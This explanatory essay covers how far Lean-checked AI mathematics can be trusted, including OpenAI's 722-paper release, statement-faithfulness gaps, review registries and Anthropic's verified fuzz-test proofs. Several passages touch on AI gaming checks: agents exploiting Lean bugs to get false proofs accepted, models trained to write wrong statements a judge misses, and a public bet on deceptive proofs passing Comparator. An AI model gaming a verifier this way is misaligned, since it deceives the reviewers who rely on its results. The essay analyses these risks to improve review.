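The proof uses a known theorem about equations in nine unknowns. For any computer program, one can write such an equation, also containing n, that has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. "The least n for which the equation has no solution" is then the least input on which the program runs forever. Suppose the program starts from n + 1, repeatedly halves even numbers and replaces each odd number m by 3m + 1, and stops if it reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture says that this program always stops, so such an n exists only if the conjecture is false. Anyone who had to know whether it exists before translating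 the sentence would first have to settle the conjecture.

To measure how hard such questions are, the paper uses the Solvability Complexity Index, which counts how many limits a computer has to take to get the answer:

- **Index 0:** A program can work out the answer and stop.
- **Index 1:** A program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but it may never be able to tell that it has settled. The halting problem is an example. Guess "no" while the program runs, and change to "yes" if it stops.
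- **Index 2:** The computer needs a limit of such limits. Whether n exists is a question of this kind.

For yes-or-no questions about whole numbers, this agrees with the arithmetical hierarchy, an older classification that counts alternations between "there is" and "for all". "There is a step at which the program stops" has one such phrase, and "There is an input such that, for all steps, the program is still running" has two. Bastounis and colleagues construct examples with every higher index by adding more alternations to the definition of n. No finite number of limits is enough for all of them, which is what they mean by calling faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem".

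The mathematics is correct, but it applies to a very demanding translator, one that must either translate every text faithfully or correctly report that no faithful translation is possible. Translating a definition of something that does not exist counts as an error. A system can be useful without meeting this standard, since it can report that it does not know whether n exists and ask the author. Bastounis and colleagues suggest that a trustworthy system would sometimes have to do this.

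A translator can also put the sentence into Lean without knowing the answer. Lean can express "there is a least such n, and the following equation holds for it", which is false if n does not exist. If the author only meant to assume that n exists, the translator can write the assumption as a condition instead. Choosing between the two requires judgment about what the author meant, but not a solution to the Collatz conjecture. The hard question is left to the proof, since Lean won't accept that n exists until someone proves it. The danger Bastounis and colleagues identify is real when an AI uses Lean's default value of 0 for a number that doesn't exist, but a reviewer can look for that.

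The theorem limits human translators as much as AI ones, so it gives no reason to prefer human reviewers. It is a reason to distrust anyone who promises perfect translation, but it concerns only the worst case. Programmers regularly prove that particular programs stop, and mathematicians that the objects they define exist.

The known failures of large translation projects have had simpler causes. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined Meta's library of 26 textbooks. One user checked a book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalized, and could not find any formalized statement without a fatal error. Another found that in algebraic geometry the system had succeeded only on results that Mathlib already contained. These findings are much worse than what Meta's team reported after experts inspected one book, and the users reached them by reading the files.

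## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers

On October 6, 2026, four weeks after announcing its Navier-Stokes result, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by the same unreleased model. The papers fall into 372 groups of related results in seventeen branches of mathematics. *OpenAI maths release*, by the journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026), reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to the count in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

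### What the Lean code covers

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI wrote that it was sharing Lean formalizations of "many of the proofs" and would add more as it obtained them. According to Constantin, it also warned that some results without a formal version could have problems. OpenAI did not claim that the code for a paper covers the paper's main theorem.

Published counts of the papers with Lean code differ. Two days after the release, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported that Lean had checked the main result of 162 papers, or 22%. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. In mid-November, Buzzard wrote on Xena that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. He also wrote that 290 theorems did, which is 40% if each paper has one theorem. Some of the difference could come from counting different things, since a paper's Lean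 code can leave out its main result, and from OpenAI adding formalizations after the release. The higher percentages may also be shares of the 372 groups, since 162 is 44% of 372. On any of these counts, more than half of the papers had no Lean code.

Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. His impression is that OpenAI published what it had while some formalizations were incomplete.

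His example is paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. The conjecture is about local rings, which describe a shape near one of its points. Each local ring has a multiplicity, a whole number that is 1 wherever the shape is smooth and usually larger elsewhere. The curve y² = x³ has multiplicity 2 at the origin, where it comes to a sharp point. Lech conjectured that if a local ring R maps to a local ring S by a flat map, then the multiplicity of R is at most that of S. Flatness roughly rules out sudden jumps from one point to the next. Projecting the curve y² = x³ onto the x-axis gives a flat map from the ring of the line, with multiplicity 1, to the ring of the curve, with multiplicity 2.

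A Lean version of the conjecture that omitted the flatness condition would be false. The formulas x = t² and y = t³ trace the same curve, and they give a map in the other direction, from the curve's ring to the line's. This map is not flat, and the multiplicity falls from 2 to 1.

The Lean code for paper 194 avoids that problem because it doesn't state the conjecture at all. Its main theorem is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls the corollary "already an impressive achievement", and a reader can rely on it if the formal statement is faithful. The conjecture still depends on the written argument. Someone who heard only that paper 194 "comes with Lean code" could easily trust the conjecture as much as the corollary.

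Comparator cannot detect this, because it checks the proof only against OpenAI's challenge file, which contains the corollary. A reader can find the gap by matching the Lean theorem to a numbered result in the PDF, which is much easier than judging whether a definition is right. An AI judge could plausibly do this for all 290 theorems, and a registry could require authors to name the numbered result. For now, readers are finding such cases one at a time. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, believes the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, which relates spaces to algebraic structures, also omits the main theorem.

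A later release had a smaller gap between what Lean checked and what the papers claimed. In December OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to which any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's standard smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, while the papers claim infinitely many. One counterexample disproves the conjecture, so the Lean proof is enough if its formal statement is faithful. Only the claim of infinitely many counterexamples depends on the written papers.

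A short note in the paper can prevent the confusion. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) is a computer science paper whose proofs, text and Lean code all came from AI agents. It lists the cited results that are not formalized, and its repository matches each numbered result to the Lean code and notes where the two differ in form. The human author also states which parts they read, including the main Lean definitions and statements.

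### What people had checked by November

Buzzard wants several questions answered before anyone calls a theorem correct because of its Lean code. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper, and the second is whether the code compiles. Outsiders should compile the code themselves, with some care. Buzzard ran Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. Code that compiles can still add an axiom or exploit a bug in Lean, as Tao warned in February.

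For many of the papers, nobody had answered all of these questions by November 12. Buzzard added that he had no reason to expect any of the tests to fail and that nothing prevented people from running them.

One result did get an early outside check. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how regularly the primes are spaced, and one of the new papers proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, but they did point to an independent replication of this proof. They also saw little room for a rigged statement, because it takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own zeta function. The part about that function amounts to this:

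```
∀ s : ℂ, 7 / 8 < s.re → riemannZeta s ≠ 0
```

Even here, a reviewer has to check the case s = 1, where the zeta function is infinite. Mathlib assigns it a value of about −0.98 there, and the formula still holds with that value. The formula would have been false if Mathlib had used 0, as it does for division by zero.

Within those four days OpenAI had also withdrawn three papers and repaired fourteen others. None of the three had Lean code. Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, the kind of mistake that Lean catches in a proof. The formalized papers are probably safer, but three withdrawals are weak evidence of that. If 55% of the papers had no Lean code and errors occurred at random, all three would come from that group about one time in six. The evidence is weaker still if the three papers share one sign error, because they are then closer to a single case.

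Papers in the release also depend on each other. One addresses a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, proving that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof uses two other results from the release, which were unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. A Lean version that took those two results as assumptions would show only that they imply the conclusion. The assumptions would appear in the formal statement, where a reader could see them.

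### A closer look at an earlier release

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI had published ten results, all with Lean proofs, which have been studied more closely. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that the proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the challenge files 55.6 kilobytes, about 1/379 as much. But the challenge files contain 218 definitions of their own. The challenge file for a result about the difficulty of a computing problem defines its own Turing machines and its own version of the complexity class NP. According to OpenAI's records, AI agents reviewed the whole project.

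One of the ten results, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, was publicly disputed. The conjecture concerns groups in which every element x except the identity has infinitely many conjugates (elements of the form gxg⁻¹). A critique published within a day claimed that OpenAI's groups fail this condition. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and others found an apparent error in its group theory. Four weeks later, the two sides still disagreed.

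Kallel and El Louadi are mistaken to treat this as a question that Lean cannot settle. They argue that the lemmas that establish the condition might not apply to the groups OpenAI used. But by their own account, the formal statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way, and Lean would have rejected a lemma applied to a group that it doesn't cover. Their critique could be right about the groups in the written paper, but not about those in the Lean proof unless Lean has a bug.

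Someone does have to read the other definitions. The conjecture also requires a condition called property (T), which concerns all the ways a group can act on certain spaces, usually infinite-dimensional. Lean sorts its types into levels, called universes, and OpenAI's definition covers only spaces on the same level as the group. Kallel and El Louadi say an expert has to decide whether this matters, though they do not call it an error. It does not matter for a countable group. If a space violates the condition, so does some part of it that can be described with countably many coordinates, and every level contains a copy of that part. An AI system could write out this argument in Lean so that later readers would not have to repeat it.

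A more thorough review is possible when someone is willing to do it. _Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE_ (2026) describes a project in quantum complexity theory in which AI agents wrote all the Lean. One of the original paper's authors and the project team then read the final theorem and every definition it uses, down to Lean's most basic notions. They had only one theorem to check, and one of its human authors was there to explain its intended meaning. No person wrote the new theorems in OpenAI's release, though a reviewer can consult whoever posed the original problem.

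### Proof as a social process

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, criticizing it, simplifying it and using it in other work. Formal proofs that a computer program works correctly were too long and tedious for anyone to read, so they thought such proofs could never earn the same belief.

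DeMillo and Lipton now apply the argument to OpenAI's release. They object that a model can misread a conjecture and then flawlessly prove the wrong version, and they use Euler's polyhedra as an illustration. They write that mathematicians are spending days working out whether the AI understood its questions, but they do not name a formal statement in the release that turned out to be wrong. They also read OpenAI as implying that human checking is obsolete once Lean has accepted a proof, though OpenAI's announcement does not claim this.

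Their objection about usefulness would apply even if every statement were right. They argue that a proof nobody can read conveys a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", and teaches no one a method. They are right that it teaches no method, but the single bit can be very useful. Mathematicians have proved many theorems on the assumption that functions like zeta have no zeros in certain regions. According to Leech and colleagues, the 7/8 result removes that assumption from many of these theorems, and nobody has to understand its 199-page proof to benefit. If most readers will only ever learn whether a paper's result was verified, it matters even more that they know which statement was checked.

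DeMillo and Lipton also propose a test in which an AI company chooses one theorem, submits an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and sends someone to explain the result, defend its formal definitions and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so the company would not need special permission. This would be a useful way to review statements, because a named person would have to answer for the definitions. Reviewing 290 theorems this way would be slow, but a company could start with the most important ones.

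Some of the strongest concerns about the pace come from people who build formal libraries. Ten days after the release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, supported the idea of a large, coordinated formalization effort but were "deeply concerned" by calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They wrote that such an effort, if done poorly, would more likely than not cause lasting damage.

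### Believing Lean on authority

Friedman, who called his belief in Lean-checked claims an appeal to authority, writes in Proofs and Prompts that he does not consider himself to *know* that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them. He follows Descartes, who accepted only what survived his most determined attempts to doubt it.

Friedman borrows the mathematician David Bessis's example that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who doubts this can try to picture a line that meets the circle three times, and failing will convince them. Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who resists every step. Friedman says Lean automates the skeptic's role, but a proof passing Lean's check does not convince readers the way their own doubting does.

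By this standard, mathematicians do not know much of what they cite. Few people who use the classification of finite simple groups have read its 15,000-page proof. Ordinary proofs also leave out many steps. David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, writes that, to his knowledge, no mathematician has ever tried to submit an article that kept strictly to this system. Readers of published mathematics have always trusted that someone has filled in the missing steps or could do so.

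Friedman's point is stronger for the formal statement, because a skeptical colleague can object to a definition or a proof step, while Lean only rejects steps. A reader who skips the statement relies on whoever did read it, and most of OpenAI's theorems had no named reviewer.

### The regress argument

DeMillo and Lipton also argue that formal checking never removes the need for trust, because every checker must itself be checked. They write that a mathematician who accepts one of OpenAI's Lean proofs must trust the language model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture on trust in software, which showed that a compiler can insert a back door into a program whose source code contains nothing suspicious.

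The first item on their list does not belong there, since the kernel rechecks the proof however the model found it. But the danger from the software is real. In the summer of 2026, AI tools found several bugs that let false proofs through, and Lean accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. DeMillo and Lipton report that Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs, also missed the errors because it had the same blind spots. Programmers can fix such bugs and write checkers that have less in common. This regress is about whether a proof is valid, and better software makes it less worrying.

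A similar argument about faithfulness is harder to answer with better software. It goes like this:

1. An automatic check passes a formal statement as faithful to an informal one.
2. The result is a reason to believe the statement is faithful only if there is a reason to trust the check.
3. If that reason is a second automatic check, the second check needs a reason too, and so on.
4. The chain must therefore go on forever, run in a circle, or end with something that people trust for another reason.

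Kallel and El Louadi give a stronger version, which they trace to a 1988 paper by James Fetzer about computer programs. They argue that a mechanical check can compare only two formal objects, so checking a formal statement S against an informal question Q would first require a formal version of Q, say S′. But then someone would have to check whether S′ is faithful to Q, which is the same problem again. They conclude that the chain of checks always ends with a person judging, unaided, that a formal object has the intended informal meaning.

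This shows that nobody can *prove* in Lean that a statement is faithful to an English sentence. The argument applies to the tests by Han and colleagues, which need a reviewed reference statement, but it doesn't rule out an AI judge, because a language model can compare the Lean text with the English directly, without any S′.

The weaker argument in the numbered list is valid, but it also applies to people. A human reviewer's approval is a reason for belief only if there is a reason to trust the reviewer. People missed many errors in ProofNet, and trained reviewers often disagreed about hard textbook statements.

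People can disagree about even a famous and carefully prepared formal statement. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, where the number c may depend on the packing. Kallel and El Louadi list this as a mismatch because they think the intended theorem needs one c for all packings. But for any single packing, c/r shrinks to zero as the ball grows, so the formal version implies Kepler's claim about the density of an infinite packing. Using one c for all packings would give a stronger theorem than Kepler's claim requires.

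In practice, people stop the regress by trusting reviewers whose earlier verdicts have held up, and an AI judge can earn trust the same way. In *Beyond Compilation*, people rarely overturned the AI judges' acceptances, which is a reason to trust those judges on similar statements that nobody has read. People still have to decide which verdicts were right, but they don't have to review every statement. Some verdicts can also be tested without anyone's opinion, for example when Lean confirms a counterexample.

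A track record is evidence only about cases like those it covers. The AI judges that did well on ProofNet failed to recognize most of the faithful statements among longer, harder theorems, and most of OpenAI's results are research mathematics. A judge's record can also go out of date when the models it reviews improve, as GPT-5.2's did.

Deliberate attacks are a further problem. After the October release, theHigherGeometer passed on a forecast that begins "Lean has a good track record BUT we are in uncharted territory here." Lean earned that record over years when nearly all its users wanted correct proofs. As the bugs of that summer showed, the record is much weaker evidence of how Lean holds up when AI agents search for any way to get a proof accepted. An AI judge has the same weakness. If developers train a model to write statements that a particular judge will accept, the model may learn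 to write the wrong statements that the judge misses, and the judge's earlier record will no longer describe its performance.

OpenAI's formal statements had no such record by mid-November, because nobody had systematically compared them with the papers. Checking a random sample would have been a start, although sampling saves proportionally less work on a small set. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of 290 statements were wrong, a reviewer would have to check about 180 and find no mistakes. With 100,000 statements, checking about 300 would give the same assurance.

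## Registries and libraries that divide the review between people and AI

Checking a sample of OpenAI's statements would help with a single release. Four projects from 2026, called Palomar, Tau Ceti, Lean Pool and VibeRegistry, try to review Lean results as a regular service. They divide the work differently:

| | What people do | What AI and other software do |
|---|---|---|
| Palomar | Submit finished projects | Check the proof, and compare the statement with a description in words |
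| Tau Ceti | Write plans for the library and rules for reviewers | Write the Lean and review it |
| Lean Pool | Oversee what enters the collection | Find projects, review them and keep them working |
| VibeRegistry | Sign off on statements | Check the proofs |

### Palomar's two checks

According to the Lean FRO, the nonprofit organization that develops Lean, Kim Morrison launched Palomar in August 2026. Terence Tao, who sits on its scientific advisory board, compares it to a preprint server in *Palomar* (2026). Palomar records a fixed version of a project that its authors keep elsewhere. A submission has a challenge file with the claimed statement, a solution with the proof, and a description in ordinary language. Apart from its header, a very small challenge file could look like this:

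```
/-- A number is powerful if p² divides it whenever the prime p does. -/
def Powerful (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → p ∣ n → p ^ 2 ∣ n

theorem consecutive_powerful :
    {n : ℕ | Powerful n ∧ Powerful (n + 1)}.Infinite := by sorry
```

The theorem is that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive powerful numbers, such as 8 and 9 or 288 and 289. Here `sorry` is a placeholder for the proof, which belongs in the solution.

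Comparator then checks the solution against the challenge file. It builds both in a sandbox and exports their definitions and theorems as plain data, which contains no code that could interfere with the comparison. The theorem and every definition it uses must be the same in both exports. Comparator also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and the kernel rechecks the exported proof. Palomar adds two independent proof checkers, NanoDa and con-ron, which submitters cannot turn off.

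Comparator would reject a solution that used an easier definition of "powerful". But suppose the challenge file itself wrongly called a number powerful if the square of *some* prime divides it. The theorem would then be easy to prove, because any n of the form 36k + 8 would work (4 divides n and 9 divides n + 1). Comparator would accept the proof, since the two files agree.

Palomar relies on a language model to catch that kind of error by comparing the description with the challenge file. Here the description would require every prime factor to appear at least twice, and the model should flag that the Lean version requires this of only one prime factor. AI judges have done well at such comparisons on textbook exercises but badly on longer research-level statements, which are closer to what Palomar receives. Tao writes that the two checks "fall well short" of human peer review, and strongly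 recommends that a person also look at a submission.

The model's comparison can also miss errors because the same submitter provides both the description and the challenge file. If an AI system misreads a theorem in a paper and writes both from its misreading, the two will match. Palomar asks submitters to list their sources and say whether the project formalizes, adapts or independently proves each result. But it warns that passing Comparator does not establish that a result is faithful to its source, new or mathematically significant.

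Palomar's website, the *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics*, publishes the exact statement, the libraries it uses and the review comments, so readers can compare the statement with the source themselves. A Palomar entry for OpenAI's paper 194 would have shown readers that the Lean code proves a corollary, not the famous conjecture.

### A short file can still take a long time to read

Palomar limits a challenge file to 1,000 lines and 100 KiB. Each definition needs a precise mathematical meaning and a comment explaining it. The file may import, directly or indirectly, only Lean's core, Mathlib, Tau Ceti and CSLib, a computer science library. The proof can use any other library if the project fixes its version.

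A file of the maximum length would take about a day to read at the pace of Ilin and Nugent's reviewer. Few results should need a file that long. The challenge files for all ten of OpenAI's August results would together fit within the size limit for a single file.

But the limits apply to the file, and a reader may have to understand much more than the file contains. The five-line statement of the classification of finite simple groups would easily meet them, even though it depends on thousands of lines of definitions in Tau Ceti. Palomar prominently flags entries that import Tau Ceti or CSLib, because these imports add to what a reader has to trust. Its website can also hide those entries and show only the ones that rely on Mathlib.

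The explanatory comments make a file easier to read, but they can share the definition's mistakes. In the example above, both the comment and the Lean definition count 0 as powerful, because every number divides 0, although mathematicians normally mean only positive numbers. This adds 0 and 1 as a pair of consecutive powerful numbers. The extra pair doesn't affect a theorem about infinitely many pairs, but it would make it false to claim that 8 and 9 are the smallest.

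### People plan Tau Ceti and AI writes it

In the Tau Ceti library, people write "roadmaps" for areas such as partial differential equations and knot theory, mostly in ordinary prose with a little Lean, and other people review them. AI agents then write all of the library's Lean code, and AI models review each contribution. People may report a problem in the code but are supposed to leave the repair to an agent.

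People also write the rubrics that the reviewing models follow. According to Tau Ceti, the rubrics tell a model to be adversarial and look for wrong formalizations, vacuous statements and difficulties moved elsewhere instead of solved. The model can approve the contribution, ask for changes or block it. The contributor can revise the code or answer the objections, then ask for another review.

People therefore decide what the library should contain and leave models to check whether the Lean code matches it. A good roadmap can prevent some errors by settling ambiguities early. For instance, it can specify that "ideal" means a two-sided ideal, a detail that the matrix exercise in Fyan's audit left out. But no person has to read the Lean definition that an agent writes from the roadmap.

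The project's founders call definitions formalized by AI "a priori, untrustworthy" and don't expect the initial review to change that. Like Pollack, they expect trust to come later, as other work builds on the definitions. They are also working on tools for quickly auditing long chains of definitions.

This is reasonable for a library with years to mature, but Palomar already allows challenge files to import Tau Ceti. Palomar accepts only marked versions, most of which have passed a security audit. That protects users from malicious code, but not from definitions that describe the wrong object.

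### Lean Pool has to keep old statements working

Lean Pool collects finished projects by people and AI and updates them as Lean and Mathlib change. Its co-founder Vasily Ilin argues in *Lean Pool* (2026), a paper written mostly by AI, that Mathlib grows too slowly to cover research mathematics because of its strict human review. In September the collection had 211 projects and 3.2 million lines. By late November it had 406 projects and 14.9 million lines, according to its *lean-pool* page.

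Visitors do not need to read most of those lines. Each project has a card that pairs its main results with informal versions, and the 211 projects had 837 main results in total. Programs check that the named theorems exist, that their proofs are complete and that they add no axioms. An AI review service has also examined whether the statements are faithful, how novel and significant they are, and how good the code is.

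There is little evidence about how good those reviews were. Ilin found 69 pairs of reports on the same contribution, and the two verdicts agreed in only 37. These figures cannot show how consistent the service was, because no pair was known to cover the same version of the code, and a verdict should change after someone fixes a mistake. The reviewing model could also have changed between reports. Nobody independently judged whether the verdicts were right.

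Thorough reviews also cost much more. Early reviews had a median price of about 20 cents, but the model saw only a limited amount of each contribution. A later version split large contributions into parts and combined its findings, and its six priced reports had a median of $89 at list prices. The service was off by late September, although AI agents still inspected new submissions as part of their daily work. Tau Ceti has also switched off its automatic reviews, so contributors start them by hand. Cost may be part of the reason, since its founders write that they barely have a budget for reviewing.

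Updating a project can also change a statement after someone has reviewed it. When Lean Pool moved to a new version of Lean in September, 97 of its 191 projects stopped compiling. AI agents repaired them, and the repairs strengthened some auxiliary assumptions, including ones about sigma-finiteness. A measure, which assigns sizes to sets, is sigma-finite if countably many sets of finite size cover the whole space. If a theorem about all measures gains this assumption, it no longer covers the measure that counts the elements of a set of real numbers, which is not sigma-finite.

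Ilin acknowledges that a successful build does not show that every statement is equivalent to its earlier version. But a reviewer would not have to start again, because Lean Pool's software summarizes which statements have changed in each modified file. Palomar avoids the problem by registering a fixed version and requiring a new submission for each update. The registered statement stays the same, but it will become harder for others to build on as Lean changes.

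### VibeRegistry asks experts to sign off

VibeRegistry is the only one of the four designed around human approval of statements. Its founder, who posts on the Lean community's chat forum as GasStationManager, announced it in February 2026. *VibeRegistry / slopnet* (GasStationManager, 2026) proposes that Comparator and a similar tool, SafeVerify, check the proofs, while human experts confirm that the statements match the literature.

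Another participant suggested that language models also review the statements. GasStationManager thought this worth exploring, but had found in brief experiments on related questions that models hallucinated much more easily. The founder also assumed that authors would already have asked a model to check their statements. A second check by a similar model adds little if both models tend to make the same errors.

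A reader would learn more from an expert's signature than from an automatic tag, especially if the expert could answer questions about it later. But the registry opened with only two projects, one of them the founder's own, and it depends on experts choosing to do the work. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from an October meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard, recommends that subject experts guide the construction and maintenance of formal libraries. It also recommends that universities change their incentives as the value of different kinds of scholarly work shifts. Without such a change, a young mathematician has little reason to spend a week reading someone else's definitions.

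### Nobody has counted the errors that get through

None of the four projects appears to have published a count of wrong statements found after acceptance. Such a count would be hard to interpret, since a low number could mean that the review works or that few people have read the accepted statements.

Tau Ceti has gone furthest toward collecting the necessary data. Its code page, *TauCetiProject*, includes an archive of the project's AI reviews for evaluation. The founders also have a prototype in which people and AI judges compare two reviews of the same contribution. These comparisons could show that one rubric works better than another, but they would not reveal an error that both reviews missed.

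A more direct test would be to take statements from Mathlib, plant small errors in a few of them, submit them all for review and count how many of the altered ones pass. The result would apply most directly to errors like the planted ones, which may be easier to spot than those AI systems make by accident. But the test would at least give these projects a measured error rate, and they could repeat it whenever they changed models.

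### Authors as reviewers

These projects mostly ask someone other than the author to review a statement. Liehr and colleagues would have the author review it first. Their November 2026 guide shows mathematicians how to have a language model formalize a paper, using a basic set of prompts for papers of up to 150 pages that need little that isn't in Mathlib. The model writes the proofs, and the author checks that the theorem in Lean matches the one in the paper.

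This is practical because learning to read Lean takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it. The three mathematicians taught colleagues with a game. A language model gave them two Lean versions of a theorem, one taken from Mathlib and one with a subtle error, and they had to find the error. (The same game could supply planted errors for testing a registry.)

Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that about 10 hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that AI had formalized his own papers correctly. He took the Lean course in 2025 and thinks he was probably its worst student. More than a dozen people in his research community have now verified papers in Lean.

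If other mathematicians can learn as quickly, the number of reviewers will grow with the number of human-written papers. Authors also have an advantage over outside reviewers because they know what they meant, so they can notice when a Lean statement matches the paper's wording but the wording left something out.

Taylor's 10 hours made him confident, but his confidence does not measure how many errors he would catch. Two of the three trained reviewers in the *Beyond Compilation* study overlooked the series that Mathlib's `HasSum` excludes, and even an author who knows the theorem well could easily do the same. An AI system could help by listing the Mathlib conventions that affect a statement and giving an example of what each one excludes. The author would then only have to decide whether the theorem was supposed to cover those examples.

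Taylor's community also had unusual help. One of his collaborators taught the course, and another, Muñoz-Lahoz, built a Lean library that covered the core theory of their field within two months. In a field without such a library, authors would have to read many more new definitions. Authors also want their own theorems to pass, which is one reason journals ask other people to referee papers. Review by authors could remove much of the routine work, but an important result would still need a second reader.

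### When no author understands the result

The argument for author review fails when no human author understands the theorem. In a release like OpenAI's, the person who gave the model a problem may know little about the subject. If the problem is an existing conjecture, someone who has worked on it can read the Lean statement. But the shortage of experts then becomes a problem again, because the reviewer is no longer one of the paper's authors.

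It is less clear what to check when an AI system both proposed and proved the theorem. Palomar has a separate category for results that first appear in a Lean project. For these, the submission's own description may be the only informal version, so the language model can check whether the submission is consistent but has no earlier text to compare it with.

A new definition in a theorem that an AI system came up with can mislead readers, even though there is no mathematician's intent for it to misrepresent. If the system calls a ring "regular" in an unusual sense, people will misread the theorem even if the description defines the word correctly. The theorem may also be true but of no interest to anyone.

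Someone who wants to *use* the theorem can compare it with their purpose. For example, an engineer who needs a bound that holds for every input can check whether the theorem assumes that the inputs are positive. Leaving the review to users would avoid reviewing the many results that nobody ever needs. But the first user may be another AI agent, which imports the theorem into a larger project without anyone asking what it means.

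### A bet on expert attention

In 2026 two specialists in formal verification made a public bet about deceptive proofs. One predicts that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-written Lean proof that passes Comparator and takes experts at least 48 hours to recognize as flawed. For the proof to count, at least two experienced Lean programmers must have spent time examining and discussing it. The flaw can be a subtle mistake in the statement or a weakness in Lean itself. The other specialist, who reviews Lean code for a living, is betting that no such proof will appear. The loser will give $256 to a charity of the winner's choice.

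If the first specialist wins, at least one bad proof will have gotten past Comparator and two days of expert attention. That would be a serious warning for registries, where most entries will get less attention than a proof experts are debating in public. It would be weaker evidence about statement review if the flaw were in Lean, and the specialist betting against it concedes that he gave less thought to mistakes in the statement.

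A win for the other side would be harder to interpret. It could mean that experts caught every flawed proof quickly, or that nobody published a suitable one. A flaw that no one discovers within the year also cannot count toward the bet, although this is the most worrying kind for a registry.

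## Proofs about software, where no textbook states what was meant

A reviewer of a mathematical theorem can usually compare the Lean statement with a paper or textbook. Software rarely comes with anything so exact. It may have some comments and a few tests, and its users may disagree about what else it should do. Before anyone can prove a program correct, someone has to write a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do. AI systems now write specifications as well as code and proofs.

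### One property for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing. A fuzzer repeatedly runs a small test program, which passes random or malformed input to some of the library's functions, and waits for a crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that software converted the existing tests into formal specifications. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a proof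 assistant similar to Lean.

The proofs cover 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each one, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). A typical memory error is writing past the end of the space reserved for some data, which attackers can exploit. A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs that each proof covers.

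Anthropic and Theorem chose this property, and whoever wrote the fuzz tests had already chosen which functions to run. Nobody had to ask each library's developers what they intended, since hardly anyone wants a memory error. The 239 specifications also have the same form, so a reviewer can check that form, the conversion software and the formal model of the computer once instead of reading every specification. A mistake in any of these shared parts could affect every proof, so they deserve a very careful reading.

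The proofs cover only the functions that the test programs call, and only in the ways those programs call them. They apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, but most phones and personal computers use other processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions. Claude also found and wrote fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. A proof that depends on one of these fixes does not protect anyone still running the old version.

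The property is also modest, since a decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would never crash. Assertions can help. For example, a test might compress its input, decompress the result and check that it matches the original. But a compressor that left every file unchanged would also pass that test, so to rule it out someone has to specify what compression should produce.

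For one library, a public document states what the software should do. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, follows RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. A reviewer can compare the formal specification used in the proof with that standard.

Most programs have no such standard. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A banking program that lets a customer withdraw the same money twice may run without any memory errors. To prove that it never does this, someone has to write down the rule, and a rule about bank accounts can't be used to check an image viewer.

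Theorem's rocq-dove, a tool for testing AI translations of programs from Rocq to Lean, derives a specification from the original program. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes the specification as a theorem that any valid translation must satisfy. People can review the tool once and use it for many programs, but a valid translation will reproduce any mistake in the original.

### How a sorting specification goes wrong

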